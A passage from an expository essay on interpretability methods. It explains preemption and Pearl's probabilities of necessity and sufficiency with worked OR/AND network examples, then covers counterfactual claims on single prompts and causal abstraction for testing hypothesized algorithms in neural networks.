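Holding N at its normal value hides S's contribution, because N's activation already reflects the signal it received from S. To detect that contribution, researchers have to identify first what produced the output and then what produced N.

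A component can be necessary for a second component that is necessary for the output, even if the output does not depend on the first. Mueller borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which a boulder rolls toward a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depended on ducking, and ducking depended on the boulder, but survival did not depend on the boulder.

A search that keeps only components with a clear effect on the output can miss how the network builds its features. Marks and colleagues had found a circuit in Pythia-70M that continues numbered lists. It included a feature that promotes the next item in a sequence, but nothing in the circuit showed how the model computes it. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the target. The new circuit contained features for specific numbers in the first layer, for sequences of numbers in the next, and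 for increasing sequences in the one after that. It also contained features for numbers in citations, which may only reflect the sample of text used. Researchers who call a feature necessary or sufficient should therefore state what it is necessary or sufficient for, which could be another feature.

### Probabilities of necessity and sufficiency

The definitions so far give yes-or-no answers. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, in *Probabilities of causation*, measures necessity and sufficiency as probabilities instead. Let $Y_1$ be the output when someone sets A to 1, and $Y_0$ the output when someone sets A to 0. The probability of necessity (PN) and the probability of sufficiency (PS) are

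$$PN = P(Y_0 = 0 \mid A = 1,\, Y = 1)$$

$$PS = P(Y_1 = 1 \mid A = 0,\, Y = 0)$$

Among cases where A and the output were both on, the probability of necessity (PN) is the share in which the output would have been off without A. Among cases where both were off, the probability of sufficiency (PS) is the share in which switching A on would have switched on the output. According to Pearl, PS reflects whether A has an active process that can produce the output, and PN reflects whether other processes could sustain the output without A.

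Pearl argues that a good explanation needs both sufficiency and necessity. The oxygen in a room is necessary for a fire, but it is a poor explanation because it is normally present without a fire. A shot from 1,000 meters is very unlikely to kill anyone, so it has a low probability of sufficiency, yet it may be what killed a particular victim.

Suppose the other input, B, is on with probability $p$, regardless of A. In the OR network, switching A off turns the output off only if B is off, so PN is $1 - p$. If A and the output are both off, switching A on always turns the output on, so PS is 1.

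In the AND network, if A and the output are both on, removing A always switches the output off, so PN is 1. If A is off, the output is off regardless of B. Switching A on then switches the output on only if B is on, so PS is $p$.

| Network | How often B is on | PN of A | PS of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A OR B | 90% | 0.1 | 1 |
| A OR B | 10% | 0.9 | 1 |
| A AND B | 90% | 1 | 0.9 |
| A AND B | 10% | 1 | 0.1 |

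Under a yes-or-no test, A is "sufficient but not necessary" in both OR rows, even though removing A changes the output in only one case in ten when B is usually on and in nine in ten when B is usually off. A is also "not sufficient" in both AND rows, although in the first of them switching A on produces the output 90% of the time.

The measures also detect A in the third network, (A OR A′) AND B, where A failed all four simple definitions. Suppose A′ and B are each on 90% of the time, independently of each other and of A. PN is 0.1, because removing A turns the output off only if A′ is off. When A is off, the output is off unless A′ and B are both on, so it is off with probability 0.19. Switching A on turns the output on if B is on and A′ is off, which has probability 0.09. PS is therefore 0.09 divided by 0.19, or about 0.47.

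Pearl also defines the probability that a cause is both necessary and sufficient (PNS), which is how often the output would be on with A and off without it. PNS is $1 - p$ for the OR network and $p$ for the AND network, or 0.1 and 0.9 when B is on 90% of the time. A yes-or-no test that requires both conditions excludes A from both networks. PNS distinguishes the two, because changing A usually changes the output in the AND network and seldom does in the OR network.

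All these probabilities depend on the inputs. In many patching experiments, the corrupted prompt switches off both A and B. Restoring A alone in an AND network then never restores the output, so the measured PS is 0. If the corrupted prompt switches off only A, the measured PS is 1. Researchers therefore need to report their prompts along with the probabilities. PN doesn't solve preemption either. In the network with a backup, PN is 0 for the main component N because K always takes over.

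### Necessity on a single prompt

PN depends on what would have happened in individual cases, and Joshi and colleagues think patching experiments usually can't support claims about that. They use Pearl's three levels of causal questions: whether two things are correlated, whether changing one changes the other, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. Patching provides evidence at the second level. It shows that intervening on a set of components is sufficient to shift the output on average, so the set can be used to control the behavior. Whether the set was necessary for the answer to a particular prompt is a third-level question.

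"Sufficient" is unusually broad here, covering any intervention that changes the output, including noising. Joshi and colleagues recommend running both noising and denoising as a practical step toward testing necessity. They also reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could interpret roughly half as stronger than the evidence supported. That judgment depends on reading verbs such as "encodes" as causal.

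Pearl answers third-level (counterfactual) questions in three steps. The first, abduction, is to infer the hidden circumstances of the case from what happened. The second, action, is to change the supposed cause. The third, deduction, is to work out what would follow in the same circumstances. Joshi and colleagues argue that standard patching performs only the second step and lacks the model needed for the other two.

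Researchers can repeat a network's run exactly, whereas a doctor can't return a patient to the moment before a treatment to see what would have happened without it. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) explains that a network has no extra randomness inside it, so the input and the intervention together determine every activation and the output. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes this as a standard way to treat a network as a causal model. Abduction, which means inferring the hidden circumstances of the run, is trivial because the researcher already knows the prompt. The remaining two steps in working out the counterfactual are to ablate the component and run the network again. If the model chooses its words at random, the researcher also has to reuse the same random numbers.

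*The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) carries out all three steps for individual neurons by changing the input and running the unchanged network on the new input. Mueller also thinks such counterfactuals are easy to get in neural networks, because researchers completely control the computation.

The objection holds for heads, neurons and other parts that a researcher can specify exactly. Joshi and colleagues count components as necessary on a given prompt if setting them to zero changes the output, which a researcher can check with one extra run. An average over many prompts isn't enough, because it may hide prompts on which the ablation had no effect.

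Two parts of their argument still hold. First, a counterfactual claim has to specify what stays fixed. For example, the result of ablating the name movers on an IOI prompt depends on whether the backup heads can respond. Second, repeating the run doesn't help with claims about concepts. To find out whether a model would have refused a request without its representation of harm, a researcher first has to know which activations represent harm.

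### A feature as a variable in an algorithm

Causal abstraction addresses the problem of concepts by starting with an explicit hypothesis. As *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) describes it, a researcher writes down an algorithm that might solve the task, with inputs, intermediate variables and an output. The researcher can set any intermediate variable to a chosen value and calculate what the algorithm would then produce. The researcher then matches each variable with a part of the network, makes the same change there, and compares the outputs. On this approach, a part of the network is a feature if changing it has the same effect on the output as changing the matching variable in the algorithm.

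Suppose a network adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. A researcher hypothesizes that it first computes $V = x + y$, stores $V$ along a certain direction in its activations, and then adds $z$. To test this, the researcher runs the network on $(1, 2, 3)$ and on $(4, 5, 6)$, then copies the value along that direction from the second run into the first. If the hypothesis is right, $V$ changes from 3 to 9 and the output from 6 to 12.

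If the output stays at 6, the direction has no effect in this run, perhaps because another part of the network also holds $V$. If it becomes 15, the direction probably holds the final answer, because 15 is the sum for the second run. An output of 15 would be a complete success under an ordinary patching score, because the patch restored the second run's answer.

Necessity and sufficiency then become predictions about particular cases. If the algorithm is A OR B, switching A off should change the output only when B is off. When B is on, the output should stay the same, so finding no change supports the hypothesis and does not count against A. If the hypothesized algorithm includes a backup, a researcher would need to give the backup its own variable and predict what happens when either component or both are ablated.

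The drawback is that researchers need a hypothesis before they can test anything. Mueller adds that when a hypothesis fails, researchers can't tell from the scores what is wrong with it. A successful test can be ambiguous too, because different algorithms can match the same network, as Méloux and colleagues found with XOR.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* questions whether causal abstraction is enough for mechanistic interpretability. One reason for doubt is that the result depends on how freely researchers may search for the part of the network that matches a variable in the algorithm. A search can find a match that training did not create, such as the direction Makelov and colleagues found in an MLP with random weights. Before anyone says that a model represents a concept, Joshi and colleagues therefore want evidence that the direction also works on other kinds of data and that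 its effects combine with those of other interventions as the algorithm predicts.
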